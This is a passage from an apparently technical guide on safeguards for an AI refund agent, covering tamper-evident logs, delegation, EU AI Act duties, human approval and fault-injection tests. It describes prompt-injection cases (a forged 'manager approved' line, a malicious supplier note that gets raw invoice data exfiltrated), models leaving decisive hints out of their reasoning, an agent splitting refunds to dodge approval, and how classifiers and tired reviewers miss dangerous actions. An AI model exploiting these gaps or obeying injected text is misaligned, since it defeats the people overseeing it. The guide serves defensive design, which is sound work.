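This guarantee reduces availability. If the log store is down 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year, about 3,650 of the shop's 3.65 million yearly complaints will have to wait. Adding a second store and accepting an entry in either one cuts the downtime to about 32 seconds a year, provided that the stores fail independently. Two stores in the same building, or with the same expired certificate, may well fail together. Requiring an entry in both stores protects the record better but roughly doubles the downtime of a single store.

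An agent should not issue refunds while its log is down, though some operators would rather let it continue. A customer can wait an hour for a $60 refund, and if refunds continued without a log, anyone who broke the log could then take money unseen. The agent can still read the refund policy, because the gateway can hold those log entries locally until the log store recovers. The hardest case is an agent whose inaction does harm, such as one that disconnects hacked computers from a network. Its runtime could reserve a small local log that only those few emergency actions can use.

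If the runtime refuses actions it cannot log, an attacker can also stop every refund by filling the log store. Under the CEN draft, the provider chooses how the system responds to a logging failure, but the technical documentation has to specify what the system does when, for example, the log's memory is full.

### Detecting changes to the record

Writing an entry on time does not stop somebody from editing it later. Engineers make edits detectable with a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short fixed-length value. The same text always gives the same value, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a second text that gives it too. In a hash chain, each entry stores

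hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the new event, hᵢ₋₁ the value stored with the previous entry, ‖ means that the two are joined end to end, and H is the hash function. The first entry uses a fixed starting value, h₀. Each value therefore depends on every event before it.

For example, a toy function could multiply the previous value (initially 0) by 7, add the refund amount and keep the last two digits. An employee sends a friend an undeserved $85 refund and later changes the amount in the log to $25.

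| Entry | Refund | Original value | Value recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | $85, changed to $25 | 05 | 45 |
| 3 | $90 | 25 | 05 |
| 4 | $40 | 15 | 75 |

If the employee changes only the amount, anyone who recomputes the chain gets 45 for the second entry, where the log has 05. If the employee corrects that value too, the third entry's value no longer matches. The toy function is far too weak for real use, because changing $85 to $185 leaves the last two digits the same. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose values are 256 bits long.

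An employee who can write to the whole log can recompute everything after the edit. The values 60, 45, 05 and 75 form a valid chain. The only remaining evidence is a copy of the original last value, 15, kept outside the employee's control, either by an auditor or in a storage account from which the shop's own administrators cannot delete anything. A digital signature does not replace the outside copy if the same employee can use the signing key.

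The outside copy also exposes missing entries at the end. If somebody cut off the last two, the shorter chain would still be valid, but its last value would not be 15. If the shop sends a copy every minute, an insider could still rewrite up to a minute of entries undetected. That is about 56 entries on average, since the shop writes two for each of its 40,000 daily tool calls.

Chains are slow to check. To verify the second entry against the latest value, an auditor needs every event after it, and the shop adds about 29 million entries a year. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, shortens the proof by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one value remains. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d, this final value, called the root, is

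root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d)).

To prove that the second entry belongs to the log, the shop gives the auditor that entry, the hash a and the combined hash H(c ‖ d). The auditor computes b from the entry, combines it with a, combines the result with H(c ‖ d), and checks that the final hash matches the root held outside the shop. A proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂ n hashes, so a log of 29 million entries needs 25 hashes, or 800 bytes with SHA-256. The auditor does not have to see any other customer's complaint. A similar short proof shows that today's log begins with yesterday's log, unchanged.

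### False and missing entries

None of this shows that an entry was true when the gateway wrote it, or that the log is complete. If a bug makes the gateway send $600 and record $60, the chain will preserve the wrong figure. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a stray access token. A call made with such a token can bypass the gateway, leaving no entry and no gap in the numbering.

The shop needs a second record that the runtime did not write. Its payment service keeps one, so the shop can match each payment to a log entry by the idempotency key. A payment without an entry means something bypassed the gateway. An entry marked "paid" without a matching payment means the logged result was wrong. Comparing the amounts would expose the $600 bug and the employee's change from $85 to $25, even if the employee had rewritten the entire chain.

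This comparison works best for money. The shop can use the database's access log for customer records and the email provider's list of deliveries for messages. Some tools have no independent record. For those, the shop can only be as sure that the log is complete as it is that the agent cannot bypass the gateway.

### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they act. The record should present this reasoning as text that the model generated, not as the explanation of the action, because experiments give reason to doubt that it describes what caused the action.

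In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic inserted hints into multiple-choice questions. A model that switched to the hinted answer had very probably used the hint, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old now, and the percentages may not apply to current ones. But the result shows that reasoning can look complete while leaving out what decided the answer.

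Some providers also return only a summary of the reasoning, so the log should state whether it holds the original text or a summary.

The model's text still has some value for an investigation. If the model wrote that it would split a $150 refund into two to avoid the approval, an investigator should take that seriously, but the absence of such a sentence does very little to show that the model wasn't trying to avoid it.

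A better way to learn why an agent acted is to repeat the turn with one input changed. To test whether the false line "manager approved $150" in the complaint led the agent to propose the refund, an engineer can restore the recorded context and run the same model 100 times with the line and 100 times without it, with no access to real tools. If the model proposes the refund 80 times with the line and twice without it, the line was almost certainly a cause. The need to run such tests is a strong reason to record the inputs and the exact model version. The test becomes impossible once the provider withdraws that version, so an investigator may have to act quickly.

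### Agents that act through other agents

The record becomes harder to interpret when an agent passes work to sub-agents. Suppose the refund agent asks one sub-agent to examine a photo of the broken machine and another to prepare the payment. If all three use the same credential, the payment service's records won't show which of them made the request.

Each sub-agent therefore needs its own identity and credential, and each log entry should include the whole chain of delegation: customer 881, the refund agent in run 5202, and the payment sub-agent in run 5204. The log should also contain the refund agent's instruction to the sub-agent, because a model wrote it and it may differ from what the customer asked for.

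Permissions should only shrink along the chain. If P₁ is what the first agent may do, P₂ what its sub-agent may do, and so on, then

P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Pₙ.

The gateway can check this each time an agent delegates. Otherwise an agent that may not pay refunds could start a sub-agent that may.

Existing login standards cover part of the problem. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, lets a token name the person a program acts for and the program itself, with earlier programs nested inside. However, the standard requires services to ignore the earlier programs when they decide on access. The chain would appear in the shop's log, but a payment service that follows the standard would not refuse a request because of an unsuitable agent earlier in the chain.

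Standards specific to agents are at an early stage. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute, asks how companies should identify agents and which metadata is essential. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that identity systems do not yet provide the level of detail expected for agents. WorkOS, a vendor of login software, reads the paper as leaving open how to handle chains of agents. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project also excludes external agents from untrusted sources for now. A shop whose customers send their own agents to request refunds would therefore have to work out for itself how to identify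 those agents.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines a common format for data about running software. It represents a run as a trace, made up of timed pieces of work called spans, such as a model call or a tool call. Each span has its own identifier and also records the identifiers of its parent span and its trace. These correspond closely to the run and parent fields in the minimum record.

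OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define standard names for the details a runtime records, such as `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.tool.name` and `gen_ai.agent.id`. With shared names, a company can switch monitoring products without rewriting its runtime, and it can trace the request behind a complaint through software from several suppliers.

OpenTelemetry's conventions suit debugging and monitoring better than accountability. In 2025 they were still marked as in development and had no standard fields for the gateway's decision, the rule behind it or the approver. Prompts and tool arguments were not recorded by default, partly because they often contain personal data. A bigger problem is that records can be lost before they reach the log. OpenTelemetry's usual method holds finished spans in memory, sends them in batches, and by default discards new ones once 2,048 are waiting.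 This protects the application from a slow log server, but it also lets the agent keep acting when the log is unavailable, when it should refuse to act.

The shop can use both. The gateway writes the audit entry itself and includes the trace identifier, so an investigator can go from the entry to the detailed trace if it still exists.

### Privacy, redaction and retention

A complete audit trail contains names, addresses, complaints and sometimes photographs. It is also designed to be hard to delete, which is a problem when a customer has a legal right to have their data erased.

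The usual solution is to keep personal text out of the chain. The runtime stores the complaint separately, along with a long random number called a salt, and puts only a hash of the two in the chain. To erase the complaint, the shop deletes the text and the salt. The hash stays, so the chain can still be verified. The salt is necessary because personal data is often easy to guess. Without a salt, somebody with a modern graphics card could hash every ten-digit phone number within seconds and find the one that matches.

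Redaction before storage is riskier because free text may contain the cause of an error, as the false approval did. A filter that reduces complaints to a few categories would destroy that evidence. Software should remove card numbers, which no investigator needs, but it is usually better to keep the rest of the text for a limited time, restrict who can read it, and log each access.

The retention period can depend on the log's purpose. Debugging traces might last 30 days, while audit entries should last as long as somebody could reasonably dispute the action. For systems that could cause irreversible harm, the European draft CEN published in May 2026 requires logs to last until people can identify the harm and attribute it. For the shop, this would apply to messages that disclose one customer's details to another, since the victim may not find out for a year or more.

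### EU duties and the logging standard

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. A refund agent would probably fall outside this category. The European Commission's *Article 12* states that high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system both after its sale and in operation. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* translates this into engineering terms. For example, a log of individual model calls lets a provider find the inputs that led to unwanted behaviour.

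The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For all other high-risk systems, providers must work out which events are relevant.

Two further articles of the EU AI Act set storage rules for providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name (Article 19, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), and deployers, the organisations that use it (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both must keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation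 that financial law already requires.

None of the three articles mentions hash chains, outside copies or refusing to act without a log. A provider could comply with their wording using records that its own administrators can edit, although the Act's separate cybersecurity rules may require more. The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) of the European Parliament and Council left the wording of all three unchanged, but it allows the Commission to limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for AI in certain regulated products if the rules for those products protect people equally well.

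ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging, describes what should trigger a log entry, what the entry should contain, and who should have access to it. The 2025 draft makes risk the main basis for choosing which events to log. It requires organisations to identify what protection the logs need against changes, but it lists tamper checks only as something that logging can include. The draft's introduction says that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until the system is running.

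The vote on the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 closed in February 2026, according to ISO/IEC (2025). In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the text had reached the final-draft stage, the last before publication. In July, Portail Qualité's Luxembourg data sheet *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed the standard as under development, while DIN's project page for the planned German edition, *Artificial intelligence*, lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026. The European draft prEN 18229-1 builds on ISO/IEC 24970 and adds the link to the AI Act. CEN plans to publish the European standard at the end of May 2027, about six months before the Act's first duties for high-risk systems apply.

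## Escalation to human operators

Escalation means handing a decision, or a whole run, from the agent to a human operator. The refund agent's fourth guarantee, that no refund above $100 goes out unless a person approves it, depends on escalation. The gateway can hold a payment until an approval arrives, but it cannot ensure that an employee opens the request or considers it. How much protection escalation gives depends on which cases the runtime sends to people and how often those people notice a problem.

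### What should trigger an escalation

The most dependable trigger for escalation is the type of action, because the gateway can apply it without a model's judgement. The gateway looks up the harm grade the shop gave each tool and holds every refund above $100.

Low confidence is a weaker trigger for escalation. The runtime can obtain a score for how likely the proposed action is to be right, and send the case to a person if the score is below a threshold. Jones, writing for the AAIF, argues that the runtime should make this comparison because the model should not decide alone when to hand a case to a person. But Reid and colleagues list misstated confidence among the common faults of language models, so the organization running the agent has to compare the scores with real outcomes before relying on them.

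The runtime can also escalate when it detects an anomaly, such as a fifth refund to one address in a week or a complaint that contains instructions to the agent. It should pause the run while a person reviews the anomaly, because an alert alone does not stop the agent, as OpenAI's delayed stop in September 2026 showed.

When a run reaches its limit on turns, time or money, the operator takes over the whole complaint instead of approving or rejecting a single action. From then on, the runtime must block the agent's pending messages and payments. Otherwise, the agent may send the customer a refusal after the operator has already apologized.

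### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a proposed action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead, c the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, and R the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the shop pays R and still loses p(1 − c)L on average from the errors the reviewer misses. The review is worth its cost if R + p(1 − c)L is less than pL, which simplifies to

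p × L × c > R.

If a review costs $4, a wrong action loses $500 and reviewers catch 80% of wrong actions, the shop should escalate an action when the probability p that it is wrong is above 4 / (500 × 0.8), or 1%.

This version assumes that reviewers never refuse a correct request. If they refuse a share f of correct requests, and each wrongful refusal costs W, the condition becomes

p × L × c > R + (1 − p) × f × W.

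If reviewers refuse 10% of correct requests at a cost of $20 each, the threshold rises to about 1.5%.

The formula can conflict with the $100 rule. For a loss of $150, the simpler version gives a threshold of 3.3%, so the shop would skip the review if fewer than 1 in 30 of these refunds were wrong. The shop should keep the rule anyway, because nearly all of these refunds could be wrong during a deliberate attack, even if few are in ordinary traffic. The formula is more useful for refunds below the fixed limit, where the shop has to choose a cut-off for confidence scores or anomalies.

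In long tasks, operators must also decide when to check the agent's work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) chooses check points that minimise total time, including the time to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. If step 3 of 30 goes wrong, a check after step 10 leaves eight steps to redo, and a check at the end leaves 28. In an experiment with 48 people, intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. A model that minimises time is little help with irreversible actions, which need to be checked beforehand even if this slows the task down.

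### From the pause to the payment

When the gateway holds a $150 refund for a broken coffee machine, the runtime should go through six steps.

| Step | What the runtime does | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause with saved state | Ends the run as "waiting for approval" and saves the context and the proposed call | After a restart, the request is gone, or the model proposes something else |
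| Show the exact action and evidence | Displays the amount, order, item and recipient, with the complaint and any earlier refunds | The reviewer approves the model's summary, which omits a refund paid yesterday |
| Bind the approval | Stores the approval with those exact details | The amount changes to $1,500, and the gateway still finds an approval on file |
| Let it expire | Accepts the approval once, within 15 minutes | An unused approval from March authorises a payment in June |
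| Recheck before acting | Confirms that the item still has no refund and the order is still open | An employee has already refunded the customer by phone, so the customer gets $300 |
| Refuse if nobody answers | Rejects the payment at the deadline and tells the customer | The customer waits forever, or the payment goes out unread |

The safest way to bind an approval to a specific call is to show the reviewer the stored call and later execute that same call. If the model proposes the refund again after the approval, it may propose something different. Where a new proposal is unavoidable, the gateway can hash the tool, order, item, amount and recipient and compare the result with the hash in the approval. The hash should exclude the model's free-text reason, because otherwise a harmless rewording would send the case back to the reviewer.

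The request and the approval need separate time limits. The request's deadline limits how long the customer waits for a decision, while the approval's expiry time limits how old the evidence can be when the money moves. Even a recent approval can be based on facts that have since changed, so the runtime still needs the final recheck.

If silence counted as approval, a fraudster could send hundreds of complaints at night and wait for the deadline to pass. Refusing requests that no employee answers prevents this, but it is unpopular because it delays honest customers. The shop can limit the delay by alerting a second employee before the deadline and reopening unanswered requests in the morning.

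### What the reviewer needs to see

Showing the operator the exact action is sometimes not enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) describes an agent whose user has told it to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

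They tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers, 20 for each design. Every volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
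| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last design, text directly above the buttons said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but did not label this a violation. Giving reviewers more facts accounted for most of the improvement. Whether organising those facts helped further is uncertain, since the adjusted improvement was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 3.8-point deterioration to a 19.7-point improvement. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two designs.

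Ordinary products usually show the operator far less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial use are a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but allows any code in the script to run. For the refund agent, the consequence of approval is easier to state: "This customer has already received $150 for this item. Approving will bring the total to $300."

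### How many reviewers the shop needs

Suppose reviewers receive 120 requests an hour, about 29% of the shop's complaints, and spend an average of three minutes on each. One reviewer can handle 20 an hour, so the work would, on average, take up all of six reviewers' time. Six would still fall behind because requests arrive irregularly, and reviewers can't use the idle time in a quiet period to clear the queue that builds up in a later busy one.

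| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Chance that a request has to wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | No stable value | Grows without limit |
| 7 | 86% | 61% | 1.8 minutes |
| 8 | 75% | 36% | 32 seconds |
| 9 | 67% | 20% | 12 seconds |

These figures come from a formula that the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang developed for telephone exchanges. If λ is the number of requests an hour, μ the number one reviewer can handle, s the number of reviewers and a = λ/μ, then

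X = (aˢ / s!) × s / (s − a)

P(wait) = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aˢ⁻¹/(s − 1)! + X)

mean wait = P(wait) / (sμ − λ).

With seven reviewers, a is 6, X is 388.8 and the other terms in the denominator add up to 244.6, so the chance that a request has to wait is 0.614. Dividing this by the spare capacity of 20 requests an hour gives an average wait of 0.031 hours, or 1.8 minutes.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few very long), and that any free reviewer takes the oldest request. It also assumes that nobody withdraws a request and that reviewers never take breaks. Breaks matter a lot when there is so little spare capacity. If seven reviewers each rest for ten minutes an hour, they do the work of only 5.8, and the queue again grows without limit.

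Requests from an agent are often not independent. If a faulty update sends 200 extra requests at once, eight reviewers with spare capacity for 40 an hour need five hours to clear the backlog. Seven reviewers need ten hours because they have spare capacity for only 20 an hour. The shop should therefore alert an engineer when the number of escalations jumps, instead of leaving the reviewers to deal with it.

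The formula also assumes that review time doesn't depend on the queue, but reviewers may hurry when the queue is long. Waits could then be short because reviewers have stopped reading the requests, so the shop should track review times and catch rates along with waiting times. With eight reviewers, the shop pays for four minutes of reviewer time per request, so the $4 in the earlier threshold corresponds to $60 an hour for each reviewer.

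### Do people catch the errors?

The 80% catch rate was an assumption, and research on automation gives reasons to doubt it. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft in half-hour sessions, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and changed every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing malfunctions that it missed. People detected malfunctions very well when watching for them was their only task. The shop should probably have employees review refunds in dedicated shifts rather than between phone calls.

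Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that both experts and novices become complacent when using automation, and that simple practice could not overcome this. It also found that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the share of missed targets rose fourfold when targets appeared in 1% of images instead of 50%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, so reviewers in a real shop, where unsafe requests are probably rarer, might do considerably worse than the volunteers did.

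*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may well be safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To measure attention directly, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

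Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with its own automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not hurt their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Still, the result would have to be very far off to support an 80% catch rate for prompts of this kind. With a catch rate of 13.6% instead of 80%, the shop's threshold rises from 1% to 5.9%, and with a rate of 5% it rises to 16%, so fewer reviews are worthwhile.

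In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers who had more time to look did tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible tests. They found and fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Better programmers caught more faults, but people with more experience of agents did not. For the shop, this suggests choosing reviewers who know refunds well over those who are only familiar with the software.

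A visible failure made the programmers more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group included only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Experienced users also oversee agents differently from new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic usage data in which new users let the coding agent run without manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening. This may be sensible for code that programmers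 can restore, but nobody can stop a payment that has already gone out. The difference may also partly reflect which users keep using the product for 750 sessions.

### When approval becomes a formality

These findings support a serious objection to human approval. When nearly all requests are fine, reviewers learn to approve them without checking. The company's records then show that a named person approved every action, even though that person added almost no protection.

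The shop estimated earlier that the model wrongly proposes a large refund 1,825 times a year. If all of those proposals reach a reviewer who catches 80%, 365 wrong refunds go out. If the reviewer catches 5%, about 1,734 do. In both cases, the gateway's guarantee holds, since a person approved every payment.

Users often approve permission requests without reading them carefully. Of 16 people in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* linked 80 of 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files to users who had switched on automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. They may therefore be a poor reason for a runtime to stop asking for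 approval.

A better display may not make operators much more accurate at catching an agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tested a redesigned version of the record that an agent shows its users. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

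One option is to ask for approval less often and choose the cases better. If the shop removes safe requests from the queue, errors make up a larger share of what remains, which should also reduce how often reviewers miss errors because they are rare. A permission can cover more than one action and still have limits. In *Options, Not Clicks*, an experimental tool restricted each "Always Allow" to a boundary, such as a set of files, while the standard version allowed unrestricted use of the tool. The shop might let an employee approve replacement parts for one order up to a total of $120.

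People also seem to review plans more carefully than single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans and 3% of permission requests. Part of that gap may be due to taste, because a user can reject a safe plan for being clumsy. A plan also leaves out details that the agent chooses later, so the gateway should still check each payment after a person approves the plan.

Anthropic's auto mode screens each proposed action with a classifier, which blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent returns to manual approvals. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. Willison accepts that this is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% still got through. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production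 systems.

In Anthropic's counts, multiplying the classifier's miss rate by that of a human reviewer would underestimate how many commands get past both. The testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. A person adds more when they have information the classifier cannot get, such as what a manager promised the customer on the phone.

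Hossain and colleagues propose sending cases their monitor cannot decide to a reviewer, with a note of what evidence is missing, instead of blocking them silently. The monitor returns "violation", "allowed" or, when evidence is missing, "unknown". When it blocked both violations and unknowns, one agent carried out unauthorised actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52, while the number of legitimate tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120.

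The shop can also measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Many airports do this with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this makes threats less rare, gives screeners regular feedback and measures their performance. The shop could insert an invented wrong refund into every fiftieth request. The gateway must reject these refunds even if a reviewer approves them. The invented errors must also resemble the agent's real ones, or the measured catch rate will be too high.

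If reviewers catch 80 of 100 seeded errors, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. For one reviewer who catches 16 of 20, the range is 58% to 92%, far too wide for ranking employees. The shop can use the team's measured rate in the threshold formula instead of a guess.

The effect of seeding on people's vigilance is less clear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Seeding is well justified as a measurement, but the shop should not count on it to keep reviewers alert.

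For actions that the shop can reverse, an employee can review a sample afterwards. Customers don't have to wait, and the employee can take more time over each case. If the agent starts handling 1 in 50 cases wrongly, a random sample of 200 has more than a 98% chance of containing at least one error, though the employee still has to recognise it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so the sample should include the tool calls and the payment service's records. The shop can make more actions reversible by delaying them, for example by holding small refunds for an hour so that an employee can cancel a suspicious batch.

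Large refunds still need a reviewer's approval, because a single error is costly and may be permanent. But the shop should count the reviewer as one layer of protection, with a measured failure rate. The gateway should run its own checks on the order, the customer and the amount paid before the request reaches anyone.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers should be able to understand the system's capacities and limits. The European Commission's *Article 14* adds that they should be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state, for example with a stop button. They must also remain aware of automation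 bias. For remote biometric identification, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties, like the Act's logging rules, probably do not cover the refund agent. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) says the duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring.

A runtime that pauses, shows evidence and accepts a refusal does much of what Article 14 calls for. But the article sets no catch rate or maximum number of requests per reviewer, so it is unclear whether a person who stops one dangerous action in seven provides effective oversight. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for concentrating on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn about over-reliance in a manual, but the company using the system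 decides whether each employee gets 10 requests an hour or 100. Since instructions do not prevent automation bias, results from tests with seeded errors would be much better evidence of effective oversight than proof that employees had read the warning.

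## Testing the runtime with injected faults and formal checks

Planting wrong refunds shows how often employees catch them. The shop can test its runtime similarly through fault injection, which means deliberately causing errors, delays and crashes to see whether a guarantee still holds. The runtime is ordinary code, so this testing can start before the shop connects a model.

### Replacing the model with a script

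Each of the four guarantees has to hold whatever the model proposes. To test one, an engineer replaces the model with a script that returns the worst proposals they can think of. The script might propose a $1,500 refund on every turn, ignore every refusal and never send a closing message. If any script gets an unapproved payment through, the guarantee against unapproved payments does not hold.

Scripts cost almost nothing to run and give the same proposals every time, so engineers can reproduce a failure. They also create situations that a particular model may rarely produce. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, with scripts that placed a request for approval and a separate action with a side effect in the same step. In all five frameworks that can ask for approval beforehand, the separate action went ahead while the run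 was waiting for a decision. If the shop's agent proposed a $150 refund and a message announcing it in one turn, the customer could read that the money was on its way before an employee refused the refund.

Khan tested LangGraph with live models on three tasks chosen to provoke the fault. An action went ahead too early in 133 of 300 runs with GPT-4o and in none of 300 runs with a DeepSeek model. A team that tested only with the DeepSeek model would have missed the fault and could have encountered it after changing models.

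Scripted tests cannot show whether the runtime helps a real model do its job. *Mingbird* (2026) describes a harness with 628 tests that run without a live model, and notes that these tests would miss a mechanism that works as written but doesn't help the model. Measuring the benefit requires a live model, and researchers at Princeton have injected faults into whole agents for this purpose.

Many developers have not done even the scripted part thoroughly. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined ten widely used agents, whose existing tests ran on average only 44% of the lines that depend on a model's output. When they planted small bugs in that code, the tests caught 34% of them on average, ranging from 4% to 71% across projects. Using their own test generator, they found 122 real bugs, 88 of them previously unknown.

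### A fault for every guarantee

The shop needs at least one test for each guarantee, with a pass condition that leaves no room for argument.

| Guarantee | Injected fault | Expected result | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run ends | The script never finishes, and varies its calls so that loop detection misses them | The runtime stops the run at 30 turns | Exactly 30 model calls and the end state "limit reached" |
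| Every run ends | The order lookup never replies | The call times out, and the run ends by its deadline | An end state within five minutes and no process left running |
| Every run ends | An operator orders a stop while a sub-agent prepares a payment | The gateway refuses the payment, and all processes end | No payment request leaves after the gateway closes, and no process remains after 35 seconds |
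| No refund goes out twice | The runtime crashes after sending a refund but before recording the outcome | After restarting, the runtime finds the payment by its key | One payment at the payment service, and "paid" in the runtime's record |
| No refund goes out twice | The network delays a request until after the runtime has resent it | The payment service ignores the late copy | Still one payment after both copies have arrived |
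| No action without a record | The log store is down | The gateway refuses the refund | No request at the payment service |
| No action without a record | A tester deletes the last two log entries | The comparison with the outside copy fails | An alert that identifies the missing entries |
| No large refund without approval | The script reuses a $150 approval for $1,500 | The gateway refuses the payment | No payment, and the refusal in the log |
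| No large refund without approval | An employee approves after the request's deadline | The refund stays refused | No payment |

The tester should check the result of each test in a system outside the runtime, wherever one exists. *Agentic AI Reliability* (Vudathala, 2026) recommends checking the stored state rather than the agent's account of its work. For refunds, this means counting the payments at the payment service.

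The tester also needs proof that the fault occurred. In Xu's crash experiments, one test was meant to lose or delay replies after an action, but the software kept no direct evidence that it had done so. Xu had to classify all 500 results from this test on each operating system as unknown, and ran new trials with receipts for each fault. A fault that does occur may still be too mild to trigger the behavior being tested. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injects delays of about 15 seconds, which would not trigger a 30-second timeout.

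Finally, the shop should check that each test can fail. An engineer can delete the line that compares the refund with the approved amount and confirm that the $1,500 test then fails. Khan planted five such faults in a gateway Khan had designed. One set of tests caught four. The fifth mattered only if an employee's decision and a stop order arrived at almost the same moment, and catching it required a tool that tries every possible order of simultaneous operations.

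### Test doubles that behave too well

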